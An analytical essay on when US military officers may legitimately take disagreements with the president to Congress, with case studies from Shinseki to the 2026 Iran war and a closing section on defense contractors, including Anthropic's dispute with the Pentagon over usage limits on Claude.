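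The first months of the occupation are stronger evidence for him than the events of 2007. White recalled that troops in Baghdad watched looters strip the city because they had no clear orders to stop them. An official Army history quoted by the Center for Public Integrity concludes that the forces in Iraq were enough to destroy Saddam Hussein's regime but "not sufficient to replace it" with the kind of state Washington wanted. More soldiers would probably have helped in those weeks if they had also had clear orders, but they would not have undone the decision to disband the Iraqi army, which White considered one of the worst mistakes of the war.

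### Whether retirement frees an officer to campaign

A retired general has no post to lose and receives no orders to carry out policy, so he cannot disobey them. On this view, the six critics of 2006 were citizens with unusual expertise, and Rumsfeld was free to ignore them, as he did. Retired regular officers remain subject to military law, but nobody prosecuted any of the six.

Yet people listened to them because they had been generals, and Batiste relied on this. "It speaks volumes that guys like me are speaking out from retirement," he said, in a remark The Nation reprinted in *The Generals Revolt*. Viewers could easily think he spoke for officers still in uniform. A defense secretary who expects his generals to denounce him once they retire may also start choosing them for loyalty.

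During these years, the Pentagon also gave special briefings to retired officers who appeared on television as military analysts, hoping they would use their reputations to support its policies. Officials who did this had weak grounds for objecting when other retired officers criticized them.

Retired officers can also be out of date. In March 2003, when a dust storm slowed the advance on Baghdad, the retired general Barry McCaffrey warned that the invasion force had too little armor and artillery for the tank battle ahead. The Iraqi army collapsed without fighting such a battle. McCaffrey had commanded a division with distinction in the 1991 war, but he was judging the 2003 plan from outside, by the Army's traditional doctrine. The six generals of 2006 were more reliable when they described what they had seen themselves, as Eaton could with the training of Iraqi soldiers.

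Batiste's case shows the drawbacks of waiting until retirement. On Christmas Eve 2004 he introduced Rumsfeld to 250 soldiers in Tikrit as "a man with the courage and the conviction to win the war on terrorism". He told Time in 2006 that he had been seething as he said it. He could hardly have attacked Rumsfeld in front of his troops, but he did not have to praise him. Anyone in Congress who relied on that speech would have badly misjudged what a division commander in Iraq thought. Shinseki gave senators his honest estimate before the invasion, when they could still press the administration to plan for a longer and larger occupation.

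## Officers questioned about Afghanistan and Iran, 2021–2026

Carl Levin's question to General Shinseki is famous because the answer embarrassed an administration, but most officers testify without making news. *Called to Testify*, a 2025 paper by three Naval War College scholars in the *Texas National Security Review*, counts who testifies. It uses transcripts of House Armed Services Committee hearings from 11 Congresses, three between 1975 and 1996 and eight covering 2001 to 2016. It counts every appearance separately, so a general who testified at five hearings counts five times.

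They chose the House committee because they expected partisanship to affect it more than the Senate committee. The House committee's leaders change more often and compete harder for press attention, which a general's testimony helps attract.

| Congress | Officers' share of all witnesses | Appearances by Joint Chiefs | Appearances by combatant commanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–76 | 55% | 15 | 0 |
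| 1985–86 | 31% | 26 | 4 |
| 1995–96 | 31% | 23 | 10 |
| 2003–04 | 47% | 30 | 15 |
| 2009–10 | 38% | 13 | 27 |
| 2015–16 | 38% | 13 | 14 |

The officers' share was much lower at the end than at the start, but it did not fall steadily. It had dropped to 31 percent by the mid-1980s and rose again early in the Iraq war. If opposition parties were filling hearings with dissenting officers, the share should rise when one party holds the House and the other the White House. Since 2001 it has been slightly lower, or no higher, in those years, though the Iraq war may account for the difference. The count does not record whether an opposition party asks the same officers harder questions, and it stops before Donald Trump took office.

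The rise of the combatant commanders is clearer. The paper attributes it to the growing number of these commands and to the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which gave their leaders more authority. A regional commander is a valuable witness on a war because he is running it. But he lacks the Joint Chiefs' legal right to approach Congress unasked, so he usually has to wait for an invitation. Mark Esper, a defense secretary in Trump's first term, thought these commanders should usually testify only alongside a civilian from the secretary's office.

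### Milley and McKenzie on Afghanistan

The paper also examines one hearing closely. In September 2021, weeks after the Taliban took over Afghanistan, the House committee questioned Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin; General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs; and General Kenneth McKenzie, who had overseen the American withdrawal as head of Central Command. President Joe Biden had announced in April that all American troops would leave.

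Adam Smith, the committee's Democratic chairman, opened by discouraging members from asking whether the generals had agreed with Biden. He said that a president deserves "unabridged advice" and that officers cannot give it if they will have to discuss it in public afterward.

Mike Rogers of Alabama, the senior Republican, asked anyway whether Milley's professional military judgment in January had been that the United States should keep 2,500 troops in Afghanistan. Milley confirmed that it had been, until Biden announced his decision. He said he had given his opinions in a full debate and that his duty after a decision was to carry out lawful orders.

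McKenzie disclosed more when Rogers asked him what General Austin Miller, the commander in Afghanistan, had advised. McKenzie said that he and Miller held "essentially the same view". They wanted to keep about 2,500 Americans alongside roughly 6,000 troops from NATO and other partners. (*Called to Testify* attributes this answer to Miller, who was not a witness.) Rogers also asked whether McKenzie's opinion had changed over the spring, and McKenzie said, "It did not."

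Both generals defended how Biden had reached his decision. McKenzie said the president had heard his opinion "with great thoroughness", and Milley said civilian decision makers had a "wider angle" than the military. Republicans had established that Biden overruled his generals, but not that he ignored them. In the exchanges the paper quotes, the generals described their recommendations without repeating Biden's replies, which partly answers Smith's objection.

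The generals also ran less risk than the officers who testified in 1967 about bombing North Vietnam. The withdrawal was finished, so Congress could not use their answers to stop it, and Biden left both men in their posts. Representative Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, told them that under a less "addled" president "you all would be fired".

### The removals of 2025 and 2026

On February 21, 2025, Trump dismissed Milley's successor, General CQ Brown, and several other senior officers, including the services' top lawyers. Neither he nor Hegseth gave a reason. Five former defense secretaries, including Austin and James Mattis, who had served under Trump, asked Congress to hold immediate hearings and the Senate to confirm no Pentagon nominees until the administration explained the dismissals. They told members of Congress that this was part of their job.

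The chairmen of the two armed services committees were not interested in holding immediate hearings, according to *GOP Chairmen Brush Off Call for Immediate Hearings on Firings*. Rogers, who had drawn out the generals' disagreement with Biden and now chaired the House committee, said that the president had "the prerogative to have the people he wants". Senator Roger Wicker, the Senate chairman, declined to comment, saying "today is a day for me to step back". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that on the day of the firings he had thanked Brown and predicted a capable successor. The Democrats on Wicker's committee wrote to Hegseth that dismissing the lawyers appeared to violate laws protecting their independent advice, but as the minority they could not schedule hearings.

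In August 2025 Hegseth also fired Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Task & Purpose reported that the only official comment was that Kruse "will no longer serve as DIA Director". In April 2026, nearly five weeks into the war with Iran, Hegseth removed General Randy George, the Army chief of staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that officials again offered no explanation.

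Two weeks later, Representative Austin Scott, a Georgia Republican, asked George's acting successor, General Christopher LaNeve, why George was gone. "That's a question for Secretary Hegseth," LaNeve replied. *Georgia Republican says ouster of Gen. George will have 'chilling effect'* (Timotija, 2026) quotes Scott's warning that George's treatment would affect how the services operate. A Democrat on the panel praised George as "incredibly forthright" with the committee. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account summarized by The Daily Beast, Hegseth suspected George of leaking a dispute over stalled promotions to the press, which suggests that George was removed for something other than his candor with Congress.

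The administration defends the removals first by citing the president's authority, which hardly anyone disputes. PBS reported that the Pentagon and the White House also argue that Hegseth is carrying out the president's priorities and guiding the military through several conflicts. Hegseth has told officers who are disheartened by his program to "do the honorable thing and resign". When he announced General Dan Caine as Brown's replacement, he said in a statement printed by Air Force Times that Caine "embodies the warfighter ethos".

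The respectable principle behind such removals is that a president is entitled to a commander in sympathy with his policies, as General Collins told senators in 1951. But Truman published his reasons for relieving MacArthur, and senators spent weeks testing them. When the administration removes an officer without giving a reason, Congress cannot tell whether the cause was poor work, disloyalty or politics, and other officers have to guess what is safe to say.

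### General Caine's testimony on Iran

Caine became chairman after promising to give senators his personal views. By mid-May 2026, he had spent nearly 14 hours answering questions from Congress about the Iran war. Raw Story's *Military blind as leading general promotes 'fallacy' to avoid Trump's wrath* summarizes a *New York Times* report by Greg Jaffe on Caine's answers. Members of both parties kept asking how Iran had cut off oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet of the Persian Gulf, and how the United States planned to reopen it and end the war.

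Caine answered that American forces were attacking Iran's missiles, navy and arms industry and protecting troops and allies, and that the objectives had been "clear the whole time". He would not discuss the broader strategy, and he was evasive about how much of Iran's missile and drone force had survived. When members of the House committee asked on April 29 what keeping three carrier groups in the Middle East might leave uncovered elsewhere, he said he was "confident that the president always carefully considers these readiness trade-offs" (Dawn, *Gen Caine grilled on three aircraft carriers deployed in Middle East*, 2026).

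Heidi Urben, a retired Army colonel who teaches at Georgetown University, told Jaffe that this reticence harms the military itself. If senior leaders discuss only tactics, she said, their subordinates conclude that strategy is somebody else's job.

Caine was apparently much franker in private. He had repeatedly told Trump before the war that Iran would probably close the strait, according to a second account in The Daily Beast. If so, he could have told Congress that the closure was no surprise, but members might then have asked why Trump went to war without a way to prevent it.

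The contrast was sharpest in July, after the United States had resumed bombing. On July 21 Caine and Hegseth asked Senate appropriators for $87.6 billion, most of it for the war. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Hegseth, "We need straight answers," PBS reported. Three days later Caine and Vice President JD Vance raised concerns about escalation at a White House meeting, according to Scripps News' *Vance, Caine raised concerns about escalating war in Iran* (2026). Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) reports that Caine also warned that the military was short of interceptors to protect its troops and allies. It adds that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, advised that there was no point in continuing the current bombing unless Trump meant to return to major combat. Caine's spokesman would not comment on "confidential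 military advice."

The bombing appeared to pause that weekend. In August Caine privately told Trump's advisers that air power alone was unlikely to achieve the president's goals (Ynet, *Trump's top general seeks Iran war 'off-ramp' as US military options narrow*, 2026). These accounts come from unnamed sources, some of whom may have wanted the generals to look prudent. But the accounts agree, and they mean that Congress learned more about Caine's opinion from newspapers than from him.

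### The dismissal of General Sylvia

Hegseth was meanwhile searching for the newspapers' sources, and the search led to General Sylvia's dismissal in late October. CBS News noted that the Pentagon had forced Lieutenant General Joseph McGee, Sylvia's predecessor as its top planner, to retire a year earlier.

The fullest version of the accusation is in an internal Pentagon report shared with Axios. Caputo (2026) writes in *Fired general accused of being source for Wall Street Journal, NYT* that Sylvia admitted on video to unauthorized contacts with two reporters. He allegedly gave Michael Gordon of the *Wall Street Journal* classified information about Ukraine and Iran, once at a Virginia diner, where he spoke from notes he had taken on a secret document. The report lists only one conversation with Jaffe of the *New York Times*, about Hegseth's firing of military leaders.

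The Pentagon referred the matter to the Justice Department, and Sylvia may also face a court-martial. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Pentagon fires top general for alleged leaks to the media* (2026), said that classified information "is not personal property" and that leaking it for gain betrayed a trust. This is the administration's strongest case for a removal, because no theory of civilian control lets an officer decide which secrets to give a reporter.

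The public has heard only from Sylvia's accusers, most of them anonymous, and they disagree on details. *Senior US general fired, accused of leaking classified information* (Stewart, 2026) cites an official who said Sylvia had failed three polygraph tests, while the internal report lists four. *Fired general admitted to leaking classified Iran and Ukraine info, report says* (Caputo and Novelly, 2026) notes that Sylvia did not respond to the reporters' call, voicemail and text message, and Caputo could not reach him days later. The closest thing to a defense is the investigators' record that he was "comfortable" with what he had told Gordon about aid to Ukraine. CBS News' *Pentagon disclosure about fired general's failed polygraph may have violated privacy laws* reports that some attorneys think the official who disclosed the polygraph results may have broken the law too.

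None of these accounts alleges that Sylvia went to Congress, so on this evidence he did not play Congress against the president. He did, however, allegedly talk to a reporter about the dismissals that Rogers had declined to investigate, among other subjects.

### Restraint, fear or an unwilling Congress

Caine's silence can be defended. He gave his advice to the president and kept it out of a public argument, as Smith had wanted Milley to do. Milley and McKenzie were discussing a war that had ended, but Caine was testifying during one, and telling a committee that interceptors were running short would also have informed Iran.

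Restraint is a weaker explanation for Caine's evasiveness about damage to Iran's missiles, which was a military question, though some of the answer was surely classified. Senator Jack Reed had said at Caine's confirmation hearing that the unexplained dismissals sent "a chilling message throughout the ranks" (Rev's *John D. Caine Confirmation Hearing*). Reed and Scott were describing what they feared officers would feel, not reporting what any officer had told them, and the accounts of the best-known removals do not tie any of them to testimony. Unexplained removals can still make officers cautious, because nobody can rule out testimony as the cause.

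In a conversation recorded before the Iran war, Voss, Schake and colleagues (2025), in *Civ-Mil Relations*, Kori Schake proposes testing whether a system is healthy by asking whether the president can fire any officer and whether officers carry out policies they advised against. She thinks the American military passes both tests and that the real failure is Congress's refusal to use its powers. Carrie Lee, another scholar in the conversation, agrees about Congress but worries more about the officers, who may have to decide what to do if "Congress just lays down". Schake's tests measure obedience, so a military could pass both while telling Congress nothing useful.

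The events of 2026 mostly support her about Congress. A 1973 law gives a president 60 days to fight without congressional approval. When that deadline arrived around May 1, Republicans said they would defer to Trump (Associated Press' *Republicans say they will defer to Trump on Iran war* (2026)). Hegseth had told senators that a ceasefire paused the 60-day count, and he called Democratic critics and "some Republicans" the biggest adversary the country faced, in testimony reported by the Miami Herald. *Hegseth's conflicting statements, evasions drain lawmakers' patience, support* (Tucker, 2026) describes senators as openly frustrated with his shifting explanations by late July. Yet Caine had no chairman like Sam Nunn or John Stennis, eager to turn an officer's dissent into a law or a damning report, so he would have risked his post for only brief news coverage.

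Members also got better answers when they asked narrower questions. In May, Wicker asked Cooper whether the military could open the strait again. "We just did it last week," Cooper said, according to Medill, though he left the decision to the administration. Rogers was just as specific in 2021, when he asked Milley about 2,500 troops in a particular month. But by Jaffe's account, members mostly asked Caine to explain the plan for the war, which was Hegseth's job.

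The best explanation for why no officer openly used Congress against Trump's war is therefore that Congress was unwilling. It is harder to tell whether Caine's answers reflect restraint or fear, because either would lead him to say the same things. After Democrats take over the committees in January 2027, their chairmen could ask him what he recommended about Iran and when, if the White House lets him appear.

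## Whether an appeal to Congress is legitimate

In 2027, a committee may ask General Caine what he thinks of the Iran war. He has promised senators an honest answer, but the president will expect him not to undercut the policy. Almost no scholars of the American military think an officer in that position should lie. They disagree more about whether he may volunteer his opinion, arrange for someone to ask for it, or help legislators fight a decision the president has made.

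### The case for serving both branches

Officers swear loyalty to the Constitution. Unlike the enlisted oath, theirs does not include a promise to obey orders, according to National Defense University's *Civil-Military Module Discussion Questions*, a course reader for senior officers. The reader includes a 2021 article by Peter Feaver and the military historian Richard Kohn, who write that Congress is also the "civilian" in civilian control. Most military facilities display photographs of the chain of command with the president at the top. Feaver and Kohn would hang a picture of the Capitol dome next to the president's.

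Congress also needs honest officers to oversee the executive branch. *Called to Testify* borrows two terms for this oversight. "Police patrols" are routine checks, such as the annual hearings at which commanders testify. "Fire alarms" are hearings that follow a warning from a whistleblower or a reporter, for example that troops in Iraq lacked protection from roadside bombs. Patrols find little if every witness repeats the administration's position, and fire alarms depend on someone giving the warning. Eisenhower told Congress that his chiefs unanimously supported his defense program, but members learned otherwise by questioning General Ridgway.

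Congress has passed laws that let the Joint Chiefs send it recommendations, require yearly lists of what the budget leaves out, and protect letters to Congress from service members of any rank. Presidents signed those laws, so an officer who uses them is following rules that both elected branches made. Hooker, in *Soldiers of the State*, likewise thinks that the military "operates comfortably within constitutional notions of separated powers". Feaver and Kohn call testimony the "constitutionally mandated path" for an officer with legitimate concerns about a policy.

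These arguments justify candor better than they justify campaigning, because an officer can answer a question honestly without first coordinating with a friendly senator. The oath also does not settle whether an appeal to Congress is legitimate. Kohn (2002), in *The Erosion of Civilian Control of the Military in the United States*, reads the oath as a personal promise to support civilian control, which he says pervades the Constitution. He adds that officers "do not swear to strive to maximize their services' budgets".

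Members of Congress also tend to want candor from officers most when it hurts the other party. *Called to Testify* quotes Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who found Senate oversight "kinder" when the president's party controlled the chamber. Senators Stennis and Nunn were exceptions, as both used officers against presidents of their own party.

### The case that appeals undermine civilian control

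The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *Civilian Control and the Constitution* (1956) that the framers had provided for civilian control in the only form they knew, and that the Constitution now "frustrates it". In his theory, which military schools still teach, officers stay out of politics and civilians leave them alone on professional matters. That bargain is hard to keep when officers answer to both the president and Congress, because an officer who must satisfy both, and can play one against the other, has to think like a politician.

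Huntington thought the division of power between Congress and the president was bad for civilian control but still binding, so he did not conclude that Congress should give way. In a footnote, he listed several occasions after the Second World War when Congress voted the forces extra money, and noted that on three of those occasions the president refused to spend it. He thought the refusals clearly unconstitutional, though he admitted that Congress had found no way to force a president to spend. Nix (2012), in *American Civil-Military Relations*, asks whether the friction this division causes is a defect or "proof of the vitality of the constitutional system". The framers divided authority on purpose, so they should have expected some friction, but that does not excuse everything an officer does to exploit it.

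Feaver's objection starts from the principal-agent theory described earlier. *Armed Servants* treats the civilian executive as the principal and argues that officers obey partly because they expect civilians to catch and punish misbehavior. Feaver calls it "shirking" when officers pursue their own goals instead of the executive's. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, the term covers disobedience, foot-dragging and leaks meant to undercut a policy.

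Whether an end run is shirking depends on who the officer's principals are. If the president is the only one, an officer who helps a committee block a policy is shirking, as a leaker is. If Congress is also a principal, the officer may be working for it. But this defense fails for an officer who picks whichever principal agrees with him. Feaver and Kohn describe a common military complaint about oversight from officials outside the chain of command: "I believe in civilian control, but you are the wrong civilian." An officer who shops for a sympathetic committee has the same attitude.

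Feaver and Kohn also hold that civilians have a "right to be wrong". Elected officials decide because the Constitution and the laws give them the authority, not because they know more than generals, and voters can remove them if they decide badly. Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong*, calls this the principal norm for democracies and acknowledges that it strains military professionalism.

The norm that a president has a right to be wrong is a strong argument against an officer who tries to stop him from acting, but a much weaker one against an officer who tells Congress that he advised something else. Congress has the same right when it decides on money and laws, and voters can punish a bad decision more fairly if they know what the experts recommended.

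Kohn is the most worried of the three. He thinks civilian control is a matter of degree, which depends on how much influence officers and civilians each have over policy. By that measure, he believed in 2002, it had been weakening for a generation. He lists "approaching friends in the Congress" among the ways officers evade civilian authority, along with leaks and halfhearted execution of orders. One officer privately admitted to Kohn that his duty on Capitol Hill was to get Congress to restore a billion dollars that the Pentagon's civilian leaders had cut from his service's budget. Congress had every right to strengthen the office of chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as it did in 1986. But the chairman, Admiral William Crowe, had lobbied behind the scenes for this increase in his own power, against the wishes of his superior, the defense secretary.

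Kohn also worries that presidents who expect generals to take private arguments to Congress will trust them less, consult them less and choose pliable ones. As examples of how mistrust can spread, he writes that by the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo President Clinton was "virtually divorced from his theater commander", and that in 2001 Rumsfeld reviewed all of defense policy in strict secrecy so that opponents could not organize in advance. Rumsfeld shut out Congress as well as the service chiefs and regional commanders, so the fear that officers will appeal to Congress can leave Congress knowing less.

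Appeals to Congress can also make it hard to tell who is responsible for a policy. Clinton, the chiefs and Nunn's committee all shaped "don't ask, don't tell". People who disliked the policy could vote against Clinton or their senators, but not against the chiefs. But any compromise between a president and Congress blurs responsibility, so the chiefs made this worse only to the extent that they changed the outcome.

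Kohn's broader claim of erosion has held up poorly. He had already argued in 1994, in *Out of control*, that the military was more alienated from its civilian leaders than ever before. Colin Powell, whom he largely blamed, answered in The National Interest's *An Exchange on Civil-Military Relations* that "things are not out of control." Kohn later had better evidence from a 1998 and 1999 survey, in which at least half of the rising officers said military leaders should "insist" on such things as clear goals and an exit strategy when civilians consider using force. But that question concerned advice to civilian decision makers, not appeals to Congress.

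Brooks finds that military leaders have lost about as many battles for influence since 2001 as they have won. After the dismissals of 2025, she writes, "the civilians are most assuredly controlling the military". Kohn's examples are still good reasons to distrust particular tactics, but they do not show that officers were steadily taking over.

### Positions in between

Feaver and Kohn fall between the two camps. They want officers to argue frankly in private before a decision, carry it out afterward, and tell Congress their personal reservations "if directly asked". They believe Congress can compel an officer to reveal his own opinion but not what he told the president in confidence. By their rule, Caine would have to say whether he thinks the Iran war was wise, but could decline to repeat his advice to Trump.

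They also warn that candor can be "tantamount to insubordination" when officers use it to promote the military's view of decisions "already made or under consideration". That description covers nearly every decision a committee would ask about, so their distinction depends on the officer's intent, which outsiders can rarely be sure of.

Kori Schake treats Congress and the president more equally. According to *Officers and Gentlemen*, Owens's (2026) review of her book, her principles are that the military is loyal to the Constitution, subordinate to both the president and Congress, and obliged to carry out lawful orders or resign. Feaver and Kohn reject resignation for the most senior officers, because resigning, or even threatening to, puts pressure on the civilians who made the decision.

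Neither of Rodman's two tests, whether the president can fire officers and whether officers obey policies they oppose, rules out honest testimony. Ridgway criticized the Army cuts and still carried them out. But Rodman's first test requires that the president be able to fire military leaders "with impunity", which is hard to reconcile with her principle that officers are also subordinate to Congress. If a president can fire an admiral with impunity for answering a committee, as Truman fired Denfeld, the admiral can lose his post for obeying Congress.

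Owens uses the tests to defend the present administration, arguing that Trump's readiness to fire officers he suspects will not carry out his policies is a sign of health. That readiness shows that the president is in control, but not whether he fired an officer for resisting a policy or for describing its risks to a senator. Only resisting the policy violates any of Schake's principles. Owens himself writes that "dissent is not disobedience", and that officers must give their best advice forcefully but have no right to insist that anyone follow it.

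In his memoirs, quoted in *Called to Testify*, Mark Esper proposes that combatant commanders should usually testify only beside a civilian from the defense secretary's office. He applies the same rule to meetings with congressional staff. He thinks it would "reaffirm civilian primacy" and let legislators hear the civilian leadership's view.

Esper's plan would make private appeals to Congress harder, because a commander could not quietly tell a staff member which budget line to restore. It could also improve public debate. When General Shinseki estimated the troops needed in Iraq, no civilian was at the table to challenge him, and Wolfowitz rebutted him later before a different committee. Esper's rule would not have covered Shinseki, who was a service chief, but at a joint appearance senators could have made the two men defend their assumptions to each other.

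A commander may say less when the secretary's representative is sitting alongside. The 2021 Afghanistan hearing suggests that this isn't inevitable, since Milley and McKenzie revealed their disagreement with Biden while sitting beside Defense Secretary Austin, but they ran little risk by then. Under a secretary who fires officers without explanation, the same arrangement would probably make witnesses more cautious. The proposal is reasonable for scheduled hearings but much less so for private meetings, where a commander may be describing a problem that the secretary's office caused.

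### Five questions to ask about an appeal

Most of these arguments turn on a few facts about what the officer did, which suggest five questions.

- Was the officer asked? An answer to a committee serves Congress, while an unrequested one may serve mainly the officer.
- Had the responsible civilians already decided? Advice can still improve an open decision, but afterward it is more likely to obstruct.
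- Was the information true and complete? Congress cannot use its powers well on false or selective evidence.
- Did the officer tell his superior? The 1949 law requires this of a chief who approaches Congress unasked, and it gives the administration a chance to reply.
- Did the officer still obey? An officer who keeps carrying out lawful orders has left the decision with civilians.

Some of the questions matter more than others. A lie or a refusal to obey a lawful order is enough to make an appeal illegitimate. An officer who spoke without being asked may still have had good reason to, and the law sometimes allows it. Applying the questions to three cases from earlier sections gives quite different results.

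| Question | Shinseki on Iraq, 2003 | MacArthur's letter to Martin, 1951 | Powell and the chiefs on gay service members, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked? | Yes, by Levin | Yes, by Martin | Yes at the hearings, but not for the lobbying |
| Already decided? | Not finally | Yes | Clinton had promised, but had not ordered it |
| True and complete? | An honest but rough estimate | An honest but one-sided opinion | Honest opinions about effects nobody could measure |
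| Superior told? | Apparently not in advance | Apparently not | Yes, Clinton heard them in person |
| Still obeyed? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | Legitimate | Not legitimate | Legitimate testimony, doubtful campaign |

Shinseki's case is the easiest to defend. He seems not to have warned Rumsfeld, but he could hardly have cleared an answer to a question he was hearing for the first time. He also answered in an open hearing, so the administration could reply at once. Advance notice matters more when the officer takes the initiative, which is when the 1949 law requires it.

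MacArthur's letter to Martin is more defensible than its reputation suggests in one respect, because Martin had asked for his opinion. But it was illegitimate because it was part of a campaign by a commander who was breaking Truman's order on public statements and undercutting his peace offer. Truman was entitled to judge the campaign as a whole.

The chiefs of 1993 do well on most of the questions, yet they did more to defeat a president's policy than either of the other two. It is easy to defend their testimony, but not what happened outside the hearing room. In a footnote, Kohn quotes a letter from Theodore Metaxis, a retired brigadier general, who recalled the message sent to senior retired officers: "We've lost unless you can generate enough pressure on Congress to block this." Metaxis does not say in the quoted passage who sent it. He had publicly opposed lifting the ban, so he had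 no obvious reason to invent a story that embarrassed his own side. If serving officers were behind the message, they got retired officers to do the lobbying they could not openly do themselves.

### Where the questions fail

The first question is the easiest to get around. An officer can suggest what a friend on a committee should ask, then testify as though the subject had come up by chance. The record rarely shows who thought of the question. In 1956, Stuart Symington's subcommittee gave General LeMay its questions in advance. Friendly members also made sure someone asked Ridgway about the Army cuts.

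Some of this preparation is harmless, since a witness who knows the subject in advance can bring better figures. It becomes deceptive when the officer prompts the question and hides his part in it. He is then making a recommendation to Congress on his own initiative and should tell the secretary first, as the law requires of the Joint Chiefs. Committees could make this deception harder by asking witnesses under oath whether they or their staffs had suggested any of the questions. Few committee chairmen would want to, because they often benefit from the arrangement as much as the officer does.

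The second question can also mislead, because the president's decision is not always the last one. Eisenhower had decided to request a smaller Army when Ridgway testified, but Congress had not yet voted the money. Truman's choice to limit the Korean War left Congress much less to decide, so MacArthur had less excuse for reopening the matter. The question therefore has to be whether the branch with the authority to decide had finished deciding, though presidents and legislators will often disagree about that too.

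Secrecy limits how fully officers can answer Congress. In 1951 the chiefs could not publicly explain how weak the Air Force was without also telling the Soviet Union. A closed hearing helps, but only if the witness knows the relevant facts. In 1967 Admiral Sharp gave senators his honest view that the country should bomb harder, but he did not know that Johnson had a peace initiative under way, and the senators had no way to find out that he was badly informed.

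Even an officer who wants to obey may not know whom to obey when the president and Congress have given conflicting instructions, as they did to Grant. Johnson and Congress could each accuse him of disobedience if he followed the other, and no court settled the dispute in time to help him.

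## Whether AI vendors or AI systems could do the same

A company that supplies the military can also appeal to Congress when it disagrees with the defense secretary. Unlike an officer, it can refuse a contract, lobby for a different law or sue the government, and it cannot be court-martialed. The government usually responds by ending its purchases from the company.

### The second engine for the F-35

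For several years, General Electric and Rolls-Royce kept a fighter engine program that two administrations wanted to cancel. In fiscal 1996, Congress required the Pentagon to develop a second engine for what became the F-35, so that two makers would compete. According to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*, administrations budgeted for the engine until fiscal 2006 and then tried to end the program. Congress rejected the proposal four years in a row and had provided about $2.5 billion by 2009.

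Legislators also tried to make sure the Pentagon spent the engine money, since Truman's administration had not spent the money for the Navy's carrier. The defense act for fiscal 2008 ordered the secretary of defense to spend enough each year to develop and buy two engines for the F-35. In 2009 a House panel proposed holding back a quarter of the F-35 funds until the Pentagon had committed the engine money, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

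Here the officers sided with Robert Gates, then defense secretary, who told Congress that the engine would cost another $2.9 billion over five years with little benefit to taxpayers. General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, feared that paying for it would mean fewer planes. Admiral Gary Roughead, the chief of naval operations, preferred one engine because "on a carrier, space matters". Congress had a respectable case too. Its own audit office found that competition would repay the investment, although studies by the Pentagon and a research institute found that it would not.

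The engine needed new money every year, so it survived only as long as Congress kept disagreeing with the president. In 2011 Congress stopped funding it, and the Pentagon terminated the program that April. Months earlier, Schwartz had suggested that the makers put up more of their own money if they were so confident. They paid for the work themselves for a while, then gave up in December.

### Anthropic's two limits

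General Electric wanted the Pentagon to buy more of its product, while in 2026 the AI company Anthropic wanted to limit what the Pentagon did with a product it already used.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military work prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

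Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created in 2010 to keep out suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The court later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since one treated the company as a danger to national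 security and the other as essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He wrote that the decision on how the military fights belonged to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

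He signed the formal designation on March 3. It rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth's charge about a veto had some basis. Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If so, a company executive could have decided what the military was allowed to do in the middle of an operation. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms. It also found that the company could not see how the military used Claude, and could not change the model or shut it down once the Pentagon had it, which means the limits would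 work only if the Pentagon kept its word.

The Pentagon's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic more leverage than its contract did. Michael told a Senate subcommittee that the department had only one provider when he and his colleagues arrived. *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Points Out Contradiction in Pentagon's Decision*, from the office of Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, prints the exchange. Kelly asked why American forces were still using Claude against Iran if the company was a saboteur. Michael answered that the department had frozen the software so that nobody could change it during a battle. He added that Anthropic had seemed unreliable because it questioned the use of Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the court's account of what appears to be the same episode, an unnamed executive raised the question with another contractor,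 and Amodei then assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

Michael also said that every other major AI company had accepted the Pentagon's terms, though he acknowledged that one of them might have seen Anthropic's trouble as an opportunity. Anthropic's refusal mattered much less because the Pentagon had other suppliers. By September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

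Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. The court accepted that the Pentagon could choose any vendor it liked, and it rejected a claim based on the separation of powers. It declined to apply the balancing test that courts use when government employees or contractors say they were punished for speaking, but held that Anthropic would have won under it too.

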